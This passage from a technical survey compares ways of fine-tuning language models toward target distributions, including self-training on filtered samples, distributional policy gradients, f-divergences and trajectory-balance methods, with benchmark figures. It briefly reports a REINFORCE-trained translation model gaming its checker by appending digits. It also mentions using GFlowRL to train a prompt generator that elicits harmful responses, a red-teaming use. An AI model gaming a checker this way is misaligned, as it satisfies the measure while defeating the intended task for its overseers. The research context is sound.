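*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a softer rule, in which a person picks one of K samples with probability proportional to exp(r). For large K, t rounds of fine-tuning on the chosen samples give the KL-regularised target with β = 1/t. The paper proves that repeated rounds converge to the initial model restricted to its highest-reward outputs, provided these had some probability at the start. For a yes/no reward this limit is the filtered model, but a learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so the limit may be a single response.

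Mixing the original distribution back in prevents this collapse. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) shows that if a share η of the training data is selected samples and the rest comes from the reference model, a perfectly fitted model reproduces that mixture. For example, if a yes/no filter keeps only correct samples, η = 0.8, and the reference model is right half the time, the fitted model is correct on 90% of draws after every round.

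Even with a yes/no filter, repetition sharpens the model if the developer samples at a low temperature. For one-token responses, sampling at temperature 0.7 raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales. Three rounds raise the original probabilities to the power 2.9, so a correct response that starts out twice as likely as another ends up about 7.5 times as likely.

Real models don't fit perfectly and have to answer questions outside the training data, so extra rounds can still help. Singh and colleagues tested this on MATH with Google's PaLM 2-L. The second round reached 41% and the third 41.9%, while a single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%. The difference is small. In another of their tests, training on 4,000 questions gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000, which suggests that noise alone can move the scores somewhat.

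### What finite samples add

If the reference model solves a problem once in 100 tries, a batch of 32 responses contains no correct one 72% of the time, and in those cases the problem drops out of the training set. Shu and colleagues calculate that if the stored responses account for a share P of the target's probability, any model that gives only those responses falls short of the best possible J by at least β log(1/P). Training for longer on the same samples can't remove this shortfall, but drawing new samples from the improved model can, as long as the missing responses had some probability to begin with.

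Correct responses can also disappear by chance. Suppose each round keeps ten correct responses per prompt, and the next model reproduces their proportions exactly. The chance that two draws from the model differ then falls by a tenth per round on average. In the five-response example, it falls from 64% for the filtered model to 46% after three rounds and 22% after ten, although the filter treats all correct responses equally. A response that is not among the ten kept in one round never returns. Neural networks carry over what they learn from one prompt to others, so they probably lose variety more slowly than this.

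Easy prompts also supply most of the data. With 32 draws, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time yields about 29 correct responses, and one that it solves 10% of the time yields about three. ReST-EM keeps at most ten correct responses per problem, which reduces this imbalance from 9:1 to about 3:1. If the developer picks the ten at random, the target for each prompt stays the same and only the relative weights of the prompts change. If the developer keeps every correct response, the first training step raises average accuracy. If each solved prompt gets equal weight instead, that step raises the average logarithm of accuracy, which emphasises hard prompts more.

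*EmbodiedMind* (2026), a paper on models for robots, describes a stricter rule that keeps all prompts with mixed results, limits how many always-solved prompts are kept, and drops those the model never solves. Selecting responses by reward-model score can cause a similar imbalance. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four responses each, choosing the five highest-scoring responses overall takes two from one prompt and none from another. Choosing the best response to each prompt avoids this.

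Balancing doesn't prevent overfitting when there are few prompts. ReST-EM had 7,500 training problems in mathematics but only 2,342 in programming. In programming, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second round lowered test accuracy even though training accuracy kept rising.

### Do wrong samples carry useful information?

The loop assumes that the reference model can produce good responses, that the score identifies them, and that the other responses are not useful for training. The second assumption can fail even with a checker, because wrong reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. Singh and colleagues decided against using STaR's hints after finding in preliminary experiments that the hints substantially increased the number of such solutions.

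*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that discarding wrong samples makes training stable because it gives the objective an upper bound. The objective then only rewards raising the log probabilities of correct responses, which can't exceed zero. If it also rewarded making wrong responses less likely, it could push their log probabilities down forever.

However, on hard tasks most samples fail, and many of the failures are partly right. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) trained a programming agent on recorded attempts to fix real software bugs. A second language model marked the wrong steps in failed attempts. The agent saw these steps as context, but the training loss excluded them, so the agent could learn to recover from errors without learning to make them. This raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a test of bug fixing, by 3.7%, to 32.2%,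 while discarding failed attempts raised it by 2.4%.

*Hint Tuning* (2026) goes further and argues that reasoning with a wrong final answer can still teach a model how to approach a problem. In its data, the correctness filter removed mostly long attempts at difficult problems. The evidence is weaker because the filter also cut the training set from about 1,000 examples to 421, and having less data could explain part of the difference.

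Both papers take useful material from failed attempts without making any response less likely. Policy-gradient methods do make wrong responses less likely. *SIFR* (2026), which studies a different class of generative model, says repeated reward weighting fails in practice because it lacks this negative signal and because it collapses onto the highest-reward outputs. But negative signals do not always help. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that a version of RAFT came close to GRPO on mathematics, and that prompts with only wrong responses could harm policy-gradient training.

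### Where developers use it now

Recent pipelines combine the loop with reinforcement learning, often running the loop first so that the model has a reasonable chance of earning any reward. *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (2025) describes direct reinforcement learning as unstable for research agents, whose long tasks rarely succeed by chance. It trains on successful attempts by a 72-billion-parameter teacher and an early version of its own agent. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on agents that answer questions about weather, keeps at most two successful attempts per question, preferring those with fewer errors, fewer turns and shorter text. Its target therefore gives such attempts more weight than the filtered model would. The 4-billion-parameter model produced 1,801 attempts that earned full marks and used the required tool, and the 27-billion-parameter model produced 3,125.

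*WEFT* (2026) also prepares its training data before reinforcement learning, using a teacher model that completes a series of tasks in order. If one task fails, the teacher retries only that task and keeps its earlier progress. This saves computation but changes the target. Suppose two possible first steps are equally likely and both pass their check, but one leads to success 90% of the time and the other 10%. The filtered model takes the better first step in 90% of its responses. With unlimited retries of the later step, the training data would instead contain each first step equally often.

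Other developers fine-tune on selected samples between two stages of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports using about 600,000 reasoning examples selected from the model's output after the first stage, plus about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) draws four responses per question from the model after the first stage, filters them to about a million examples, and retrains the original pre-trained model on these before the second stage. In both cases, the target is a filtered version of the model produced by reinforcement learning, and that model may already be far from the reference model.

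The loop can also merge the results of several reinforcement-learning runs. *MintAct* (2026) trains one specialist each for mobile, desktop, web and visual tasks, then fine-tunes a single model on about 90,000 of their successful attempts. Each area makes up a quarter of the training mix. Because there are about 38,000 mobile attempts and 7,000 web attempts, each web attempt counts more than five times as much as a mobile one.

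Few of these reports measure what fine-tuning on the selected samples contributes on its own. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) does, in a pipeline that ends with DPO instead of reinforcement learning. Skipping the fine-tuning on selected samples lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.8% to 37.1%, but a 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 78.8%. The larger model started at 79.0%, so the full pipeline improved it by only 0.6 percentage points.

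## How does training move a model towards a stated target distribution?

When a developer fine-tunes a model on selected samples, the way they draw and filter the samples implicitly determines the target distribution. In distribution matching, the developer writes down the target distribution first, then trains a model to fit it. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) proposed this two-step procedure under the name Generation with Distributional Control (GDC).

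### Writing the target

A developer using GDC lists some features of a text and the average value that each should have. A feature might equal 1 if a biography is about a woman and 0 if it is not. Requiring an average of 1 means that every biography must be about a woman, and requiring 0.5 means that half of them must be. Many distributions meet such requirements, and GDC chooses the one with the smallest KL(· || π_ref). With features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, it has the form

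target(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + … )

where each λ is a number that makes one average come out right. If every text must have a yes/no feature, its λ goes to infinity and the target is the filtered model.

In the main experiment, the reference model was a version of GPT-2, a small 2019 model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women. Raising this share to 50% multiplies the odds by 12.5, so λ is log 12.5, or about 2.5. The resulting target is 0.65 nats from the reference model.

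A per-response reward cannot express this requirement on its own. If each biography of a woman earns a reward of 1, the average reward is highest when all the biographies are about women. Adding a KL penalty with β = 1/λ, or about 0.40, would make exactly half the biographies about women at the optimum, but a developer can find that β only by working out λ from the reference model's share. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) concludes that distribution matching is strictly more general than RLHF and includes it as a special case. However, any target that gives every response some probability is also the KL-regularised target for the reward β log( target(y)/π_ref(y) ), so the difference is smaller than this suggests. In practice, distribution matching lets the developer state a share directly and choose how to measure the model's distance from the target.

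To find the λs, Khalifa and colleagues draw a large sample from the reference model and weight each text by the exponential factor in the formula. They then adjust the λs until the weighted averages are close to the required ones. Each feature must appear in the sample, because otherwise there are no texts with that feature to weight. The table shows what the trained models produced in three of the experiments.

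| | Required | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four topics at once: science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Four topics at once: art | 40% | about 10% | 31.6% |
| Four topics at once: business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Four topics at once: sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Science in every biography, half of them about women: science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| Science in every biography, half of them about women: women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |

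Every share moved in the right direction, but those that needed a large increase fell well short of the required level. Part of the shortfall may come from the target. Khalifa and colleagues stopped adjusting the λs when the sum of squared errors fell below 0.01, so with a single requirement of 50% women, the fitted target could contain as few as 40%. The rest comes from fitting the model to the target, which they consider the harder step.

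### The distributional policy gradient

GDC trains the model with the distributional policy gradient (DPG), an algorithm that Parshakova and colleagues introduced in 2019. DPG minimises the forward KL, KL(target || π). Only one part of this divergence depends on the model, the average of −log π(y) over the target, so

∇ KL(target || π) = −Σ_y target(y) ∇ log π(y)

Estimating this sum directly would take samples from the target, which are hard to get. Multiplying and dividing each term by π(y) turns it into an average over the model's own samples:

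∇ KL(target || π) = −E_π[ ( target(y)/π(y) ) ∇ log π(y) ]

DPG samples responses from the model in training, π, and raises the log probability of each response y in proportion to a weight, target(y)/π(y). A response that is half as likely under the model as under the target distribution has a weight of 2.

The KL-penalised policy gradient has the same form with a different weight, r(y) − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ). Substituting the formula for the KL-regularised target turns this into

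β log( target(y)/π(y) ) + β log Z

The second term is the same for every response, so a baseline removes it. Both algorithms therefore depend on the same ratio between the target and the model, but DPG uses the ratio directly and the KL-penalised gradient uses its logarithm.

Suppose a model has drifted towards repeating one correct answer in the five-response example. The table gives both weights for the target with β = 0.25, after subtracting the average weight. The last column leaves out the overall factor of β.

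| | Target | Model | DPG weight | KL-penalised weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 (correct) | 0.196 | 0.05 | 2.93 | 1.87 |
| Response 2 (correct) | 0.432 | 0.80 | −0.46 | −0.12 |
| Response 3 (correct) | 0.354 | 0.05 | 6.07 | 2.45 |
| Responses 4 and 5 (wrong), each | 0.009 | 0.05 | −0.82 | −1.22 |

Both algorithms make the overused correct answer less likely. DPG pushes it down more than half as hard as it pushes down a wrong answer, while for the KL-penalised gradient the ratio is only a tenth. DPG also gives much more weight to the underused third response. These are the usual differences between the forward and reverse KL, and here they appear in a single training step.

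Despite its name, DPG does not maximise a reward. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, point out that target(y)/π(y) changes as the model changes, so the gradient of its average would contain an extra term that DPG leaves out. The average of target(y)/π(y) over the model's samples is the sum of the target's probabilities, which is 1 for any model that gives every response some probability, so training cannot increase it. The target stays fixed throughout training, and the weights target(y)/π(y) all approach 1 as the model approaches it.

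If the samples come from the reference model and the target is the filtered model, the same gradient reduces to fine-tuning on correct samples. DPG keeps drawing new samples, and a larger share of them are correct as training proceeds, so it is less likely to overfit to a small set.

Khalifa and colleagues sampled from a frozen copy of the model and weighted each sample with the copy's probability in the denominator. They replaced the copy whenever the model in training came closer to the target than the copy was.

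### Estimating Z and controlling the noise

The weight contains the target's absolute probability, so DPG needs the normalising constant. Let P(y) = Z target(y) be the part of the target that we can compute, such as π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). Then

Z = E_π[ P(y)/π(y) ]

and averaging P(y)/π(y) over the model's samples gives an unbiased estimate. Z doesn't change during training, so estimates from different stages can be pooled.

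The first GDC experiments had no prompts, so there was a single Z. It only scaled the size of each step, so Khalifa and colleagues could absorb it into the learning rate. When there are prompts, each prompt has its own Z. If the target is the filtered model, Z is the reference model's accuracy on the prompt, and leaving it out would make a prompt with 50% accuracy count 50 times as much as one with 1%.

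In *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) therefore estimated Z separately for each prompt from a batch of the model's responses. They tested this on T5-small, a translation model, which had to write numbers as digits in its French translations ("2" instead of "deux"). The share of translations that did so rose from 0.6% to about 70%, with almost no loss of translation quality. A version with a single Z for all prompts did much worse. The model trained with REINFORCE learned to add all the digits at the end of each translation, which satisfied the checker but ruined the translations. The model trained with PPO and a KL penalty stayed close to the original and hardly improved.

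Rare, large weights are a harder problem. If one response in 1,000 is correct and the target is the filtered model, the weight at the start of training is 1,000 for that response and zero for the other 999. In a much rarer case, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, found the word "Wikileaks" in eight of every million texts from GPT-2, so the first sample to contain it would have a weight of 125,000.

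Policy-gradient methods reduce such noise with a baseline, and the 2022 paper by Korbak and colleagues brought this technique to DPG. The natural baseline is the average weight, 1. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the average of ∇ log π(y) over the model's own samples is zero. But a response that the target rules out now has a weight of −1 instead of 0, so the model learns from it too. When the model matches the target, every weight is zero and the noise vanishes. Without a baseline, each sample would still push the model to make that sample more likely.

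Adding a baseline to DPG helped most with small batches. In a task that required the word "amazing", DPG with batches of 256 and a baseline needed about a million samples before half of its texts contained the word. Without the baseline, it never reached half. With a baseline and batches of 2,048, it needed four million samples.

### Does it prevent forgetting?

A model can meet a requirement by forgetting how to write most of what it could write before. When Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write very positive text using PPO with a KL penalty, the sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" made up 4,418 of 10,000 samples, and another sentence made up 3,560. None of the GDC samples they listed appeared more than once.

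The 2022 comparison used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters on ten tasks. Six of the tasks required a feature in every text, so REINFORCE and PPO could be used on them too. The table covers four of these six, and each cell gives the share of texts that met the requirement and the KL divergence from the reference model in nats.

| | REINFORCE | PPO with a KL penalty | DPG with a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
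| The word "amazing" | 100%, 78.4 | 82%, 5.9 | 69%, 4.7 |
| The word "WikiLeaks" | 100%, 117.2 | 68%, 6.0 | 77%, 7.5 |
| A word from a science list | 100%, 66.7 | 100%, 5.9 | 54%, 2.1 |
| Positive sentiment | 100%, 80.1 | 98%, 6.0 | 60%, 1.9 |

Training with REINFORCE, which has no KL penalty, led to catastrophic forgetting. On the first task, the model's texts repeated "amazing" over and over. This is strong evidence for keeping the model near a reference, which KL-penalised training also does.

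The results don't show whether DPG or PPO drifts less for the same success. PPO's drift was close to 6 nats on every task because Korbak and colleagues used a penalty that adjusts to hold the KL at that level. DPG drifted less on three of the four tasks but met the requirement less often.

Neither DPG nor PPO came near the most efficient solution, which is to filter the reference model so that only its positive texts remain. Because 17% of its texts were already positive, the filtered model would be positive every time with a KL divergence of 1.77 nats from the reference model. DPG drifted slightly further than that and was positive only 60% of the time, and PPO drifted more than three times as far as necessary.

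DPG also did better on the measures of variety, but its lead was smaller than the divergences suggest. Self-BLEU-5 measures how much the wording of samples overlaps, so a higher score means less variety. On the science list, the reference model scored 0.81, DPG 0.86, PPO 0.90 and REINFORCE 0.97.

### Using other divergences

DPG fits the target by forward KL, and KL-penalised reinforcement learning fits it by reverse KL. Go and colleagues generalised both to f-divergences, a family that contains many common measures of the difference between two distributions. Each member uses a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

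D_f(π || target) = Σ_y target(y) f( π(y)/target(y) )

When we differentiate a term of this sum, the factor target(y) cancels and leaves f′( π(y)/target(y) ) ∇π(y). Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ log π(y),

∇ D_f = E_π[ f′( π(y)/target(y) ) ∇ log π(y) ]

This algorithm, f-DPG, is a policy-gradient update that replaces the reward with the pseudo-reward −f′( π(y)/target(y) ). Choosing f(t) = −log t gives DPG, and f(t) = t log t gives the KL-penalised policy gradient. The table compares the pseudo-rewards for four divergences, each shifted to be zero where the model matches the target.

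| | Model gives the response 100 times too rarely | 100 times too often | Target rules the response out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 99 | −0.99 | −1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 3.9 | −0.68 | −0.69 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reverse KL | 4.6 | −4.6 | −∞ |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, and total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Forward KL gives very large rewards to responses to which the model assigns too little probability, and reverse KL gives very large penalties to responses that are improbable under the target. The Jensen–Shannon pseudo-reward is moderate in both cases.

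Go and colleagues tested these four divergences on 13 tasks. One or two divergences usually did best by every measure, rather than each doing best by its own. When the requirement was a particular word, training with forward KL ended further from the target than training with the others, even when that distance was measured by forward KL. They suspected that noise from large weights was the cause. In a follow-up that supports this, they repeated the test with a target that the network could represent exactly. Forward KL still lagged, so the limits of the network can't be the whole explanation. Bigger batches reduced the noise but did not close the gap.

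Training with reverse KL gave the highest scores on the sentiment task but the least varied text. The resulting model was closest to the target when measured by reverse KL and furthest from it by the other three measures. When the network could represent the target, the model trained with reverse KL lost variety early in training but later recovered it. Training with total variation had trouble when the model was near the target, when the pseudo-reward keeps jumping between −0.5 and 0.5. Jensen–Shannon always gave one of the best combinations of score and variety, and Go and colleagues recommend it as a default.

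The ranking stayed the same from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. But even the largest of these models was a version of GPT-2, so the result provides little evidence about models that reason at length before answering.

### Matching the shares of categories

Requirements on whole distributions returned in September 2026 with a method from Meta. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, control how often a model's responses fall into each of several categories, such as the language of a solution. For each prompt, the method samples a group of responses and counts the share in each category. It then adds a pseudo-reward, based on the required and actual shares, to the reward for correctness and trains with GRPO. For forward KL, the pseudo-reward is

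required share / actual share − 1

Suppose five languages should each have a 20% share, and in a group of 16 responses, one is in Hindi and 13 are in English. The Hindi response gets 2.2 and each English response gets −0.75. An earlier method, GAPO, uses the target share minus the observed share, which would give 0.14 and −0.61. Kulkarni and colleagues show that this difference corresponds to a squared-error objective. In their experiments with unequal required shares, the KL and Jensen–Shannon objectives fitted those shares better than squared error did.

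Counting categories removes the need for Z, because the shares already add up to one. It also constrains the distribution less than GDC does. The pseudo-reward is the same for two Hindi solutions even if one is far more common than the other, so any preference between them has to come from GRPO's KL penalty.

Training cannot reward a language if no response in the group uses it. Qwen3-4B, the model in these experiments, wrote almost all its mathematical solutions in English, so Kulkarni and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples in all five languages. When they then trained it for correctness alone, it lost the balance between languages and mostly used Chinese on one set of mathematics problems and Spanish on another.

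### Moving gradually from forward to reverse KL

The most detailed test on a reasoning task is the theorem-proving experiment of Kruszewski and colleagues. Their target is the filtered model, and their method, α-DPG, uses a family of f-divergences with a dial, α, that runs from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1. Without a constant factor, the pseudo-reward is

( target(y)/π(y) )^(1−α) − 1

The table gives the first term, before the subtraction.

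| α | Correct, 100 times too rare | Correct, 100 times too common | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 32 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 1.005 | 0.995 | 0 |

At α = 0.999, every correct response gets a reward of about 1 and every wrong one gets 0, so the algorithm is almost the same as REINFORCE with a yes/no reward. The reverse KL is infinite for this target, and α-DPG avoids the problem by keeping α just below 1. At low α, a correct response gets a much larger reward if the model has been giving it too little probability.

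Low values of α also reintroduce DPG's noise, so Kruszewski and colleagues clip the pseudo-reward at 10. For each response, they use the average pseudo-reward of the other responses to the same prompt as the baseline. They estimate Z from the four responses sampled for each problem, with a minimum of 0.0001. Estimating Z from 128 reference samples instead had no clear advantage.

Estimating Z this way limits what the algorithm can learn from one problem. If only one of the four responses is correct, its estimated ratio is exactly 4 however common or rare it is, unless the lower limit on Z applies. The algorithm can detect an overused correct response only by comparing it with another correct one in the same group. The estimated ratio also can't exceed 4, so the clip at 10 should never apply. This is hard to reconcile with the report that low values of α are unstable without clipping, unless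 the model changes between sampling and updating.

Kruszewski and colleagues ran the experiment in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in which a computer checks every step. Their reference model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs. They used 10,000 solvable problems and held out 200 of them for testing. They ran each method for 200 training steps, with 512 proofs per step, and then drew 256 attempted proofs of each test problem. Pass@256 is therefore the share of test problems that a model solved at least once. The table covers most of the models they trained.

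| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO, extra reward for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| GRPO trained for pass@k | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| RLOO (another policy-gradient method) | 70.5% | 81.5% |
| GPG (another policy-gradient method) | 71.8% | 81.0% |
| α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
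| α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.997 | 72.2% | 83.5% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO without a KL penalty raised pass@1 by almost 15 points, but the reference model overtook it at about 16 tries per problem and was still ahead at 256. In α-DPG, changing α traded pass@1 against pass@256. Values near 1 matched the policy-gradient methods on pass@1, and α = 0.25 gave the best pass@256.

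The proofs changed in the same way. Kruszewski and colleagues measured the entropy of the lemmas and earlier theorems each model used. It was 4.1 for the reference model, 3.9 for α = 0.25, 2.6 for GRPO and 2.5 for α = 0.999. On one problem, GRPO produced the same proof all 16 times. Training with GRPO or α = 0.999 made many moderately difficult problems easy, but the models lost the ability to solve a number of hard ones, while the α = 0.25 model lost only three.

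There is good evidence that α controls a trade-off, since pass@1 and the variety of the proofs change steadily over most of the range. The evidence that α-DPG beats other methods is weaker. With α = 0.25, it solved four more of the 200 test problems (2 percentage points) than the reference model, three more than GRPO with β = 0.1 and two more than GRPO trained for pass@k. Neighbouring values of α can differ by more than this, as pass@256 was 86.0% at α = 0.96, 81.5% at 0.97 and 83.5% at 0.98. Kruszewski and colleagues also tried 13 values of α but only two strengths of the KL penalty for GRPO. A GRPO run with β between 0 and 0.1 might have reached some of the same combinations of pass@1 and variety. The extra reward for unlikely proofs already did about as well as α = 0.9.

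All the trained models are also far from the target, which produces only correct outputs. Kruszewski and colleagues blame the loss of variety on the choice of divergence rather than on the target. Other researchers dispute this. Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether the divergence matters because it changes the best model the network can represent or the path of training. To find out, they suggest starting with a low α and raising it during training. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at high α throughout, the path would be at least partly responsible.

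The results come from one task and one reference model, and α-DPG is unstable without clipping when α is about 0.5 or lower. Methods such as trajectory balance minimise a squared error in log probabilities instead of weighting samples by target(y)/π(y).

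## How do methods get round the unknown normalising constant?

Working with logarithms avoids the large weights that make α-DPG noisy. If π is the KL-regularised target, every response y to a prompt satisfies

log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β = −log Z

A developer can compute every term on the left. For any model, the response's "implied log Z" is

v(y) = r(y)/β − log( π(y)/π_ref(y) )

If v(y) has the same value for every response, the model is the target, because log Z is the only constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the five-response example with β = 0.25, log Z is 3.33. The model that gives response 2 with 80% probability has v = 2.71 for that response, 4.69 and 5.28 for the other two correct ones, and 1.61 for the wrong ones. Training should make responses with v above log Z more likely and those with v below it less likely.

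Different methods compare v(y) with an estimate of log Z, the value of v for another response to the same prompt, or the exact log Z of a transformed reward.

### Estimating Z

The trajectory-balance loss is the squared difference between v(y) and an estimate of log Z:

( log Ẑ(x) + log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β )²

Malkin and colleagues introduced this loss in 2022 for generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which build an object step by step and aim to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a score. The name comes from imagining a total flow of Z that enters at the start, divides at every choice, and delivers to each finished object an amount equal to its score. Language models fit this framework because they build a response token by token. If the score is π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), the finished responses follow the KL-regularised target.

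*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) estimates log Z by averaging v over several responses to the same prompt. When the responses come from the model in training, the expected value of v is J(π)/β, which equals log Z − KL(π || target), so the estimate is too low on average until the model reaches the target. In the example, the expected value is 2.83, which is 0.50 below log Z. A network that learns log Z by minimising the same loss on the same samples has the same bias, because a squared loss is lowest at the average.

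### FlowRL and GFlowRL

In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer network to predict log Z from the language model's internal representation of the prompt. They drew eight responses per prompt, standardised the rewards within each group as GRPO does, and set β to about 0.067. (FlowRL and GFlowRL both use β for the inverse of this quantity, so the values here are converted.) Summing log probabilities over responses of up to 8,192 tokens made gradients explode, so they divided each sum by the length of the response.

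Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GFlowRL* that the extra network for Z is a mistake, because it starts from random values and has only a few hundred steps to learn, whereas the language model starts with billions of trained parameters and needs only small changes. To test whether the network contributes anything, they replaced its output at each step with a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Their own method, GFlowRL, uses the group average of v instead of the network.

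The table combines the results of both papers. The mathematics columns show average accuracy on six benchmarks for Qwen2.5 models. The programming results are for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 32B | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0% | 22.7% | 30.7% | 887 | 80.9% |
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% | 35.1% | 1,403 | 82.3% |
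| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% | 32.8% | 1,314 | 80.1% |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% | 37.4% | 1,549 | 83.3% |
| FlowRL with random log Z | 36.2% | 44.7% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 50.4% | 38.6% | 1,646 | 84.9% |

Replacing the network's output with random numbers did not hurt the 7B model. This is weaker evidence against the network than it seems, because dividing standardised rewards by β gives them a standard deviation of about 15, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 disturbs them little. On the 32B model, the random version scored almost four points lower than FlowRL. The gap could be due to chance, or the network could be useful at that size.

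The evidence that FlowRL is unstable is stronger. In its public training log, the gradient's size exceeded one million at 55 of 421 steps. The median size was about 1,100, compared with 0.2 for GRPO and 0.04 for GFlowRL. FlowRL may still have learned because of standard gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient larger than a set size. It failed to converge when Liu and colleagues used it to train a model to find prompts that elicit harmful responses, a task with noisier rewards. On one benchmark for this task, GFlowRL succeeded on 82.5% of the requests, compared with 80.1% for the best earlier method.

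It is less clear that the group average explains GFlowRL's higher accuracy. GFlowRL also limits how far each v can be from the average, and without this limit its accuracy on the 7B model fell from 40.9% to 37.0%. The limit therefore accounts for most of its 5.3-point lead over FlowRL. Liu and colleagues report that directly minimising the variance of v within each group raised accuracy only from 23.0% to 25.3%. But with the same samples, weights and scaling, that loss has the same gradient as one that treats the group average as a fixed number, because deviations from an average sum to zero. The large difference in accuracy must therefore come from something else in the training setup.

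The policy-gradient baselines look weak. On MATH500, one of the six benchmarks, GRPO scored 57.1%, FlowRL 67.0% and GFlowRL 76.9%. But Azizi and colleagues got 62.8% from the same base model just by lowering the temperature, and 74.0% from a GRPO model trained on other problems. The FlowRL and GFlowRL papers also report the same PPO and GRPO scores on the 7B model to two decimal places, although GFlowRL drew 16 responses per prompt and the papers list different settings for generating test answers. This suggests that Liu and colleagues reused the earlier scores instead of running the baselines themselves.

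GFlowRL has also worked on much larger models. On Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, it raised average accuracy in mathematics from 81.3% to 83.4%. GRPO reached 82.4% after 100 steps, while GFlowRL took 30. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, GFlowRL raised accuracy from 74.5% to 78.3%, and GRPO raised it to 75.8%. FlowRL did not converge on either model. In programming, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with GFlowRL reached a Codeforces rating of 2,048, compared with 1,936 for DeepCoder, which was trained from the same base model on the same data with a modified GRPO. These results are good evidence that the method is stable at scale, but its margins over GRPO in mathematics are small and reported without error bars.

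### Comparing two responses to the same prompt

Z depends only on the prompt, so subtracting one response's equation from another's removes it:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β log( π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁) ) − β log( π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂) )

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) describes two well-known methods as ways of fitting this equation. REBEL (Gao et al., 2024) minimises the squared difference between the two sides, so it needs a numerical reward for each response. DPO needs only to know which response people preferred. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people choose y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). People then choose a response 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3. DPO replaces the difference in rewards with the right-hand side of the equation and maximises the probability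 of the observed choices, so it aims at the KL-regularised target.

Trajectory balance with a group average estimates Z from a group of responses, while REBEL cancels it between pairs. When they use the same responses, their losses differ only by a constant factor. For a group of two, the average squared distance from the group average is (v₁ − v₂)²/4, and REBEL's loss is β²(v₁ − v₂)². For a larger group, the variance of v is proportional to the average squared difference over all pairs.

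The equation holds for any two responses, so the data can come from people, another model or an old version of the same model. But if people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO trains the model towards the target for a different reward. DPO also needs the choices to reflect how close each comparison was. If a reward model labels each pair once and always picks the higher score, leads of 0.01 and 5 give the same label. The loss then keeps falling as the model widens the gap, so the correct gap is no longer the optimum. REBEL avoids this because its target gap is finite.

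Both methods depend on which responses the data cover. Suppose the data for the five-response example contain only responses 1 and 4, whose target probabilities at β = 0.25 are 0.196 and 0.009. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.0196 and 0.0009 keeps the same ratio between them, so its loss is the same. The remaining 98% could all go to response 5, which is wrong. Matrenok and colleagues cite earlier work in which both responses in a pair became less likely during training. They also note that a pairwise loss may make one response less likely even when both are better than what the model usually gives.

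### Choosing a reward with a known Z

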